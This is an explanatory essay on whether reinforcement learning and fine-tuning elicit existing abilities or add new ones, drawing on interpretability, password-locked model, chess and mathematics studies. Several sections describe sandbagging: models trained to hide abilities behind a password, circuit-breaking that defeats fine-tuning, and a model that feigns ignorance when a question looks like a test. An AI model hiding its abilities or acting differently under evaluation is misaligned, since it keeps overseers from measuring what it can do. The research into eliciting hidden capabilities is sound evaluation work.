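*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows individual features through training. It uses a single sparse autoencoder, trained on activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, so that each feature stands for the same direction throughout. The main starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already had some post-training. Over 600 steps of reinforcement learning, features for paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and mathematical formatting grew stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

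The team gave each answer a strict score, which required it to be correct and in the format that training had rewarded, and a lenient score, which ignored the format. They also steered the starting model with the features that training had strengthened.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Answers in the rewarded format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
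| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the apparent gain came from putting the answer in the place the grader checked. The lenient score rose by only about three points, well within the margin of error, and steering alone did as well as training. But after another 2,000 steps of training, the strict score had risen from 5.0% to 40.8% and the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting can't explain the gain of about 11 points in the lenient score.

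Du and colleagues then examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always wrote its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. To check whether the base model could already solve them, they sampled it 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. On average it had a 23.5% chance of solving one in a single attempt, so these problems were well within its reach, and the result is weak evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

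Prompting also seems to provide most of the improvement that training does on easy word problems, but less of it on harder problems. In another comparison, worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, while the trained model scored 76.0% without them. On MATH-500, which is harder, the examples raised the base model's score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model scored 61.4%.

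One result doesn't fit a simple account of elicitation. Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that were active during arithmetic, including when the base model occasionally answered correctly. The trained model evidently relied on these features, because removing them cut its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features changed it by less than a point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the base model raised its accuracy by at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that the features are part of a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed vector can't do for it. If so, the base model already had the parts of the skill, and training taught it to keep them working together.

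### What a feature dictionary can miss

Such studies may undercount the new features that training creates, because a sparse autoencoder can only detect features it has learned. Du and colleagues avoided one common problem by including trained checkpoints in their data. However, they took activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so they may have missed features that matter only partway through a solution. The autoencoder also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and that half could include new features.

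*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* shows that the tool used to compare two models can create apparent differences between them. It compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models. The crosscoder produced thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were artefacts of how it had learned. After the researchers corrected for this, some features still seemed specific to the chat model. These responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user, and personal questions about the model's experiences.

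These features might not have turned up in a dictionary built from the base model. Wang and colleagues found their persona features that way, but when the Gemma team tried something similar, they couldn't make sense of the features that the method picked out as specific to the chat model. They suggest several possible reasons, including a poorly trained autoencoder. A crosscoder is also biased against features specific to one model, though less strongly, because a shared feature helps it reconstruct both models' activations and takes up only one place in its dictionary.

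The team therefore trained an autoencoder directly on the differences between the two models' activations. Adding the differences it captured to the base model's activations, then running the result through the rest of the chat model, closed 88% of the gap between the two models' predictions. The differences captured by the crosscoder closed 60%, and so did those it missed. Jain and colleagues' picture of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper over an old computation is therefore only partly right for this chat model. Fine-tuning did add features, but the examples concern when to refuse and how to treat the user, and none is a new mathematical skill.

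### A few tokens can carry a skill

Even a perfect count of the tokens that fine-tuning changes would not measure how much a model had learned. Suppose a grandmaster watches a club player and overrules three of forty moves, and the player wins a game that would otherwise have been lost. The player had already considered all three of the better moves, but the grandmaster's skill lies in knowing when to step in and which move to choose.

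Most words in a solution are also easy to predict from the words before them. A modest language model reading an unfamiliar proof by a great mathematician would probably rank most of the proof's tokens among its top five, although it could never have written the proof. We would therefore expect a trained model to disagree with its base on few tokens, and to choose tokens the base already ranked highly where they disagree, whether or not training had added a new skill. We could test how much these counts reveal by comparing a base model with a much stronger model trained separately.

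The difficulty of the choices matters more. Inserting "Wait" failed, which suggests that a simple rule isn't enough to make them well. ReasonMaxxer's success suggests that a model can learn to make many of them from a thousand graded attempts, provided it already solves the training problems some of the time. Together, these results suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model better at choosing what to do next, and that the base model already has most of that ability on moderately difficult problems.

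On harder problems, modest improvements in these choices compound. If a 1,000-token solution depends on ten tokens, and training raises the chance of picking each one correctly from 50% to 95%, the model's chance of completing the solution rises from about 0.1% to 60%. Yet only 1% of the tokens have become more reliable, and all ten correct tokens were already among the base model's most likely choices.

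## Tests on models known to have an ability they do not show

For most models, nobody knows which abilities go unused, so a higher score after fine-tuning could mean that training brought out an existing ability or that it added a new one. Some researchers avoid this problem by studying models with a known unused ability. They either hide an ability on purpose or find a model that does well in one setting and badly in another. They then measure how much training the model needs to do well where it did badly. The hidden behaviours that Kane and colleagues built into their models took little skill, but other teams have run such tests with programming, mathematics and chess.

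### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They count a model as having an ability if some prompt gets the model to show it without supplying the ability itself. For a translation task, a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary would not count.

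To lock a model, the team trained it on two kinds of example:

- problem → answer from a weak model
- password + problem + password → answer from a strong model

For programming, the locked model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained decoys, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would not respond to any odd sentence as if it were the password. After this training, the DeepSeek model wrote good programs when the prompt contained the password and imitated Pythia's poor ones when it didn't.

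Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password, training them on correct answers to ordinary prompts. Three of the tasks required long answers: programming, competition mathematics, and explaining what is wrong with code. On these, a single demonstration, repeated over many passes, was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, it took a few hundred demonstrations. The team suggests that a full written answer is more informative than a single letter and harder to memorise.

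One demonstration can't have taught the model to solve competition problems. Pythia-1B, which produced the weak answers, provides a rough control. The team had first fine-tuned it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, about 1,250 in mathematics, and it was still very bad at mathematics afterwards. One demonstration therefore did more for the model that already had the skill than over a thousand did for Pythia. Pythia is also much smaller, though, and would probably learn more slowly in any case.

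Demonstrations in one field also restored ability in others. Fine-tuning locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single branch of mathematics, or a single level of difficulty, fully restored their performance on the rest of mathematics. Recovery also carried over between mathematics and programming. Training on one MMLU subject restored performance on others to varying degrees. The results were similar when each field had its own password, although those models were less thoroughly locked to begin with.

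This is better evidence of elicitation than the small number of examples, since solutions to mathematics problems don't teach a model to write C++. The demonstrations must have changed something more general, such as whether the model answered as the strong writer or the weak one, and all the strong writer's skills came with that change. Looking for gains in unrelated fields could also help test for elicitation in ordinary models, though learning a general habit, such as checking one's work, might produce the same gains.

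The quality of the demonstrations limited how much ability fine-tuning recovered. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, they did better than Llama but often fell far short of what they could do with the password, however many answers they trained on. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a capable model playing a mediocre character. The team points out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

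### When there are no demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can recognise a good answer but not write one. In their simplest method, they had the locked model write 640 solutions, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solved a problem and so produced few correct solutions to train on.

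The extreme case was a model locked to produce tokens from a fixed random distribution. Reinforcement learning couldn't find good answers there, although the model could still produce them when given the password. Thousands of samples taken without the password would probably not have included a correct program either. Yue and colleagues gave base and trained models the same prompt, so their pass@k scores measure what a base model can do with that prompt, and another prompt might have brought out more.

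### Stronger locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared several ways of recovering hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning restored performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning restored it on coding tasks. This may be because a prompt has to influence only one letter in a multiple-choice answer, whereas a program is hundreds of tokens long, which gives the model many more chances to return to its weaker performance.

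Le and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning test on eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school-level science questions. They measured how much of the gap between each model's scores with and without the password was closed by fine-tuning. The average for each model was between 90% and 103% of the gap, so some models scored slightly higher after fine-tuning than they had with the password.

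They then added a second protection, circuit-breaking, which trains a model to divert its activations whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning now closed at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within four percentage points of the original model's, and removing the added weights restored the ordinary lock. Fine-tuning that works well elsewhere can therefore fail to bring out an ability that is fully present in a model.

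Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later found fine-tuning less dependable, even against the ordinary lock, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used the locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and either put five worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on a small number of correct demonstrations. The table gives each model's accuracy, with LoRA as the adapter.

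| Locked model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning an adapter | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, password only | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Instruct, password only | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Base, circuit-broken | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Instruct, circuit-broken | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Prompting did better against the password alone, and fine-tuning did better against circuit-breaking, most clearly in the base model. Both results disagree with those of Le and colleagues. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Greenblatt and colleagues also needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied by chance. The 28.2% figure had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, so a single run could have given a very different impression of what the model could do. The 19% limit also comes from a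 circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, and the released one may be easier to unlock.

### GPT-3.5 and chess

GPT-3.5 can play chess, an ability that nobody deliberately hid. In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of taking turns in a chat. Slatton (2023) gave it the record of a game in progress and estimated its strength at about 1800 Elo, a chess rating that a good club player might have. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting of about 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Slatton had earlier tried GPT-4 in chat form, with long instructions and descriptions of the board, and it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

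Others also found the completion model strong at chess. Nicholas Carlini, a casual player, lost to it and thought it played like a human. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes tests in which the blogger Dynomight had a range of models play Stockfish on its lower settings. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played competitively.

The forum post on GPT-3.5's chess mentioned earlier, now titled *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), describes attempts to bring this skill into the chat model. The first tests compared prompts. The chat model's moves were illegal about 5% of the time with the best prompt and more than 25% of the time with the worst. The completion model made illegal moves only 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. Its prompt was the record of an invented world championship game between Magnus Carlsen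 and Ian Nepomniachtchi, with a header that gave their ratings and listed the model's side as the winner.

The author then fine-tuned the chat model to choose good moves, using the same games in two layouts. One gave all the moves so far in a single block, like a printed game record. The other split them into alternating user and assistant messages. After fine-tuning, the models trained on the single block made illegal moves at similar rates and often chose the same move. Those trained on separate messages remained clearly worse, although a person who could play from one layout would have little trouble with the other. No version of the chat model played legal moves as reliably as the completion model.

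The post's first title said that fine-tuning is not sufficient for eliciting abilities. Commenters thought this claimed too much, and one proposed the present title. They argued that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusts only a small adapter, and that more data might have closed the gap. Also, when the best prompts for the chat model did produce a legal move, the author couldn't confidently distinguish its quality from that of the completion model's moves.

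A more basic difficulty is that the chat model and the completion model are different models. With a password lock, researchers can add the password and show that the same weights have the ability. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-3.5 or check how much training the two versions share. Dynomight considered several explanations, including that chat training had destroyed the skill and that the completion model had seen more chess games. The fine-tuning may have failed because the chat model no longer had the ability.

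GPT-4o is a better case because the chat model itself improved. Willison reports that it played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when Dynomight gave it three worked examples and had it repeat all the previous moves before giving its own. The model was then continuing a game record it had just written, which is close to the setting in which the completion model had done well. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

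### Skill that depends on the apparent player

A game record also contains evidence about how good the players are, and a good predictor of the next move should use it. In the forum post's tests, GPT-3.5's chat model did markedly better when continuing games by players rated at least 1800 on the website Lichess than games by players rated under 1400. The model may have been imitating the players, but weak players also reach stranger positions, where good moves are harder to find.

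*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) tested whether a language model trained on chess games internally estimates a player's skill. A simple classifier using the model's activations distinguished players rated under 1550 from those above 2050 much more accurately than one using activations from an untrained network. It was most accurate at the final layer, unlike classifiers for the position of the pieces. The paper suggests that the network computes the state of the board and some possible moves while also estimating the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences the choice of move.

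In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. This let them keep the position fixed while varying the rating. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings but the best move at higher ones. The network's weights are the same at every rating, so there are two main possibilities. The network may compute less about the position when it predicts a novice's move, or it may compute the same things and use them differently.

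Jiao and colleagues trained classifiers to read 172 chess concepts from Maia-2's activations, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating Maia-2 was playing at. When Maia-2 plays a novice who leaves a piece to be captured, its activations still represent the threat. These measurements show a character with less ability than the model that predicts its moves, as in the imagined example of the schoolboy doing multiplication.

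Next, the team retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, on the moves Maia-2 itself predicts at its highest rating. When the model simulated players in the lowest rating band, its share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when the layer was trained only on activations from the highest rating. As with a language model's output layer, success with such a limited change is strong evidence that most of the information behind the better moves was already present.

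However, the 82.8% probably overstates how easily Maia-2's full strength can be brought out. The team trained a separate last layer for each of 71 concepts and tested it on positions involving the same concept. Training a layer on positions with a threatened rook, for example, in effect gives it a hint to protect the rook. On positions chosen for other concepts, these layers did worse than the original in all but the lowest band. So the training found no general switch from novice to expert like the one fine-tuning seems to find in password-locked models.

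In Maia-3, a successor, the rating is literally a dial. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the formula by which a rating *k* enters the network:

*e*ₖ = γ · *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) · *e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*) / 5000.

Each *e* is a list of 128 numbers. For a rating of 2,000, γ is 0.6, so the network receives 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. Maia's developers built this skill setting into the network. A language model has to infer a writer's skill from the text, and it may not represent skill as simply. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to language models.

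### Locked and naturally unused abilities

The locked models support part of the case for elicitation, because a little training is often enough to bring an ability the predictor has to the assistant. The experiments that count bits had the same result. But circuit-breaking and GPT-3.5's chess are reasons not to treat a failed attempt to elicit an ability as proof that the model lacks it.

A locked ability may also be easier to release than one that a model has never used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a single rule, whereas a natural ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. For most tasks, they had also trained the strong model on the task before locking the ability. The model had therefore already practised giving good answers, and a little training could bring them back. A model may have had no such practice with abilities it picked up from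 scattered pretraining documents. Reinforcement learning also had an advantage, because the weak model had learned by imitating the strong one, and some of its answers were good enough to reward.

The team tested one of these worries on small networks, with 18 million parameters, that had to apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some networks learned the whole task first and were locked by later fine-tuning. Others trained on locked data from the start, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. A lock added at the end of training is apparently easier to remove, and nearly all the experiments on large models have used that kind.

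How a model came to underperform also affects how its performance can be restored. Le and colleagues compared models fine-tuned to withhold answers with models prompted to answer wrongly. In each kind, they found a direction in the activations that separated honest answers from deliberately bad ones, and they restored performance by setting the activations to the right point along it. The direction from the prompted models recovered almost none of the lost performance in the fine-tuned ones. If two artificial ways of hiding an ability differ this much, success in undoing either may be weak evidence about how to bring out an ability that nobody hid.

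However, a lock is deliberately trained into a model, and a base model that continues a question with more questions has no such obstacle. A page of text was enough to make Mistral-7B answer like an assistant. In models without a trained lock, hidden abilities probably range from those that any sensible prompt brings out to those tied closely to a particular format, as GPT-3.5's chess may have been. To study the harder kind, a commenter on the forum post suggested training a model from scratch on half chess games and half web text. Researchers would then know exactly which formats the model had seen, and could measure how much fine-tuning it needs to play chess in a new one.

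## What each view implies for the abilities the assistant can use

A model trained only on human writing may be able to work out things that none of the writers knew. Suppose thousands of people have each written down the distance from an unidentified city, City 50337, to one other city, and nobody has seen anyone else's figure. Someone who knows only that it is 16,900 km from Sydney can place it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves two possible points, and a third usually settles which is right. A model trained on all the notes could therefore infer that City 50337 is Paris, although none of the writers could have. Whether the Assistant would say so depends on what fine-tuning does.

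*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed that models can make this kind of inference. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on roughly 5,000 statements about the position of each of five renamed cities. Every reference city was at least 2,000 km away, and the team added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures. The tuned model consistently beat the baseline when asked which city each place was, which country it was in, or what people eat there. It hadn't been trained on such questions, and it wrote out no reasoning before answering. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the team put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training on them. Inferences of this kind were unreliable, especially in smaller models.

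In that experiment, the Assistant had given all the distances during training. A speaker who gets them all right probably knows where the city is, so the model had good reason to treat the Assistant as someone who knows. It is less clear what happens when every note has a different author and the Assistant wrote none of them.

### If training only selects a character

On the strict selection view, training changes which character is likely to be speaking but leaves each character as competent as before. If the Assistant is a well-informed human expert who hasn't seen the notes, the most likely answer to "What is City 50337?" is "I don't know". The model may still use its inference about the city elsewhere, for example to predict the distance in a new note. But the Assistant can't use that inference unless the model has learned some character who would know the answer.

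There could be such a character, since the corpus might include a report by someone who located a different place from scattered measurements, and the model could write a similar report about City 50337. Fictional geniuses are less helpful than they seem, because human novelists have to write their answers. Even if a novel contains a machine that can answer any question, predicting its lines well means predicting what the novelist would make up.

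The limit on strict selection is easy to state. Let *a*ᵢ(*x*) be the chance that character *i* answers question *x* correctly, and *w*ᵢ(*x*) the probability that the model gives to that character when it reads *x*. If a program samples from the model's probabilities as they are, the chance of a correct answer is

Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*) · *a*ᵢ(*x*).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the best character's success rate on any one question. It can exceed every character's score over a whole test, because the weights change with the question. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. On a test with equal numbers of legal and cryptographic questions, each scores 60%. A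 model that imitates the mixture scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Their models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Skill selection could therefore give the Assistant a wider range of knowledge than any person has. But it can't help the Assistant identify City 50337, because no author knows which city that is.

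### Averaging many fallible authors

This limit has an exception, because a program can adjust the model's probabilities before sampling from them. It usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and near τ = 0 the program almost always picks the most probable answer.

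Suppose every author answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly is right 40% of the time at temperature τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.5, and almost always near τ = 0. Low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote among the authors, so it removes mistakes that differ from one author to the next. If the authors all gave the same wrong answer whenever they were wrong, that answer would have a probability of 60%, and the model would nearly always give it at a low temperature.

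Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found this effect in chess (*Transcendence*, 2024). They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict moves in online games, using only players rated up to a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but neither surpassed its training players at high temperatures. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

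Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In support, they found that moves in common positions varied less in the games with the higher cap. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-capped model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. They warn that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

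A vote could even identify City 50337. Suppose each author guesses one of the 20 cities on their own circle. Each is right only 5% of the time, but Paris is on every circle and the other cities mostly differ, so Paris gets the most guesses and a model sampled at a low temperature would name it. But if the authors admit they don't know, the most probable answer is "I don't know", and a low temperature makes the model even more likely to give it. So whether averaging helps can depend on whether the authors were willing to guess.

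Combining what different experts know is harder. Abreu and colleagues tested questions that required two facts, each known to a different expert. A one-billion-parameter Llama model knew almost all the individual facts but answered only 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple word associations. The model got over 60% right when it wrote down the intermediate step before answering. Abreu and colleagues explain that each step then requires only something that at least one expert knows.

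Writing out the steps could help the Assistant with City 50337 too. It could recall several distances, each from a different author, and then use ordinary geometry to find where the circles with those radii meet. Each step would be something some author could do, even though no single author could have reached the conclusion. But the Assistant would have to be the kind of character who tries this instead of saying "I don't know".

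### Imitating answers and rewarding them

On the looser selection view, training can change how competent the Assistant is, so the kind of training matters. One hypothesis is that the Assistant knows what a good human expert knows, and another is that it knows whatever the model can work out. The two hypotheses mostly predict the same answers to questions that experts can answer, so examples of such questions do little to distinguish between them.

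The two hypotheses predict different answers for City 50337. Suppose that on the first, the Assistant says "I don't know" with probability 0.95 and "Paris" with probability 0.01. On the second, it says "I don't know" with probability 0.05 and "Paris" with probability 0.90. If the model learns from a human-written answer, which is "I don't know", then by Bayes' rule the odds of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19. If training instead rewards correct answers, it reinforces "Paris", and the odds of the second hypothesis rise by a factor of 0.90/0.01, or 90. It is uncertain whether a model generalises this way, because it could instead learn the single fact and nothing about the Assistant's general ability.

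Training with rewards also needs a correct answer to reinforce and a way to recognise it as correct. An answer key covers only what somebody already knows, but a program can pass unit tests even if it is unlike any a person has written, and a proof checker can accept a new proof. Training on human preferences is closer to imitation in this respect, because a rater who doesn't know which city is correct has no reason to prefer "Paris" to a confident "Lyon".

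Imitation can hold a model back. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their password-locked models on a mediocre model's answers, the models often stayed far below what they could do with the password. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with human answers. Five human annotators judged which of two blog posts a man was more likely to have written, and were right 60% of the time. A pretrained model reached 80% when its prompt contained examples with correct labels. It did worse with the annotators' labels, and commercially post-trained chat models also fell short of 80%.

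The model may have done badly because the example labels gave it little information about the task, rather than because it was imitating people who were bad at it. The annotators had labelled only 53.8% of the 48 example pairs correctly, which is hardly better than chance, so the model might have done equally badly with random labels of the same accuracy. Comparing the two would show whether it was copying human misjudgements in particular.

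Wen and colleagues also reached 80% with no outside labels. Their method starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others. It also forbids contradictions, such as labeling post A as more likely than post B to be by a man and B as more likely than A. This works when the labels reflect a concept the model already uses. It failed when the team secretly preferred poems that contained the word "sun", because nothing would lead the model to that rule.

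In a larger test, the team used this method to label 5,000 comparisons of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. So developers can use a model's own judgement when human judgement is weak, though the model's judgement is not always better.

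### If training adds skills, or makes them cheaper

Suppose instead that the base model has stored the distances but can't combine them under any prompt. Practice on simpler geography puzzles might teach it to recall distances, work out the circles and find where they cross. The Assistant could then name Paris because the model had gained a skill. This would raise *A*, the model's best success rate under any prompt and character.

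On the strict selection view, thorough testing of the base model gives an upper limit on the abilities of any assistant developers could make from it. If training adds skills, there is no such limit, and those tests will understate what the assistant can do. Relying on the base model alone would be risky, because small models that practised at the edge of their ability went on to solve problems they had almost never solved before. Marks and colleagues expect the idea that post-training mainly elicits existing abilities to become less accurate as developers do more post-training.

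*Connecting the Dots* fits each view only in part. The label "City 50337" was new to the model, so before fine-tuning, no prompt could have made it name the city unless the prompt supplied the evidence. But to work out from the distances that the city was Paris, the model had to know where Paris and the reference cities are, which it had learned in pretraining.

Another way to think about unused ability is to ask what it costs to use. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, including the cost of checking it, and *p* its chance of success. A correct answer then costs *c*/*p* on average. If training costs *T* and raises the chance of success to *p*′, it pays for itself after

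*N* = *T* / (*c*/*p* − *c*/*p*′)

correct answers. For example, suppose an attempt costs $1 and training raises the success rate from 1% to 60%. The average cost of a correct answer falls from $100 to $1.67, so a $10,000 training run pays for itself after about 102 correct answers.

On this account, saying that the Assistant has or lacks an ability isn't enough. A student with one question may not be able to afford the training that a company with a million questions would hardly notice paying for. Like pass@k, the formula assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer, as anyone with a map and a few of the notes could with "Paris". Some abilities may be expensive to reach at any scale, as GPT-3.5's chess seemed to be for people who tried to bring it into the chat model.

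### What a mistake can reveal

A wrong answer from the Assistant doesn't by itself show whether the character or the model lacked the ability. Marks and colleagues suggest three ways to read such a mistake, using the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have known better, may not have known, or may have had some other purpose, such as using the numbers in the dialogue to send readers a coded message.

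Suppose the Assistant says it doesn't know what City 50337 is. If the model can infer the answer but the character can't, a different character should do better, such as a geographer who has collected all the notes. An indirect question might also bring out the answer, for instance by getting the model to say that people in City 50337 eat baguettes. Researchers could also look for the city's location in the activations, much as Jiao and colleagues looked inside a chess model playing as a novice and found that it represented threatened pieces. If these tests succeed, developers can fix the problem by changing the character, either with a prompt or by rewarding correct answers.

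If every test fails, the model may lack the ability and need more information or practice to gain it. Marks and colleagues think some assistants miscount the letter R in "strawberry" because the underlying model lacks the ability. However, the ability could still be present even when every test fails, as it was in the circuit-broken models.

Both limits can also apply at once. If the Assistant solves 20% of a set of problems and the model could solve at most 30% playing any character, selecting a better character can add at most 10 percentage points. Reaching 90% would require teaching the model new abilities.

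Researchers could look for signs of another purpose by checking whether the answer changes with something that has no bearing on what the character knows. For example, the Assistant might name the city in casual conversation but claim ignorance whenever the question looked like part of a test. Marks and colleagues describe a case that is harder to detect. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know. In the second case, the system withholds the information even though no character is lying. Researchers might distinguish the two cases by asking about another 2024 event, provided the model doesn't switch back to Alice to answer.

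Some mistakes are hard to classify as either a lack of ability or part of the character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. It could plainly do the arithmetic, but the error seems unlikely to have been part of the character. Marks and colleagues guess that the model had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions.

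### Human-like character and human-level ability

Playing a human-like character doesn't necessarily keep an assistant near human level, because a character can have a human personality without human limits. Some assistants seem very human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. *The persona selection model* predicts human-like intentions, and says that the model's own capabilities limit how well the Assistant can carry them out. It doesn't say that human ability sets the limit. The model also learns in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and the corpus contains many stories about machines that outthink people. As reports of what real AI systems have done enter the corpus, later models may come to represent the character as more capable.

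Unsolved mathematical problems now directly test whether assistants can produce results that no human has produced. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems from the catalogue that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

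A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, after 15 and 16 hours of work. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
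|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three additional problems each cost more than the official $300 budget to solve, so the official score understated what the same model could do with more money. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per problem solved. The failures don't establish a limit on the model's abilities either. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts, and a model with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The model might also find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

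The successes are fairly secure. Lean checks every step, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when reporting on earlier results from Astra. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published knowledge cutoff later than June, before any of these solutions existed, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

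These results refute the idea that an assistant can only repeat what some human author already knew, but they are compatible with strict selection, because human mathematicians solve open problems too. To predict how a very good mathematician's work on a problem would continue, a model may have to find a proof that nobody has seen. The looser view can explain the results just as easily, since rewarding correct proofs would favour an Assistant that uses everything the model can work out. If post-training adds skills, Astra may have learned to do research mathematics after pretraining.

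Comparing Astra with the other four models doesn't help, because they may differ in both pretraining and post-training. Comparing Astra with its base version would be more informative, but a base model that has never learned to use the tools could fail for that reason alone. Researchers would first have to show it how to use them, then work out how much of any success came from what they had shown it.
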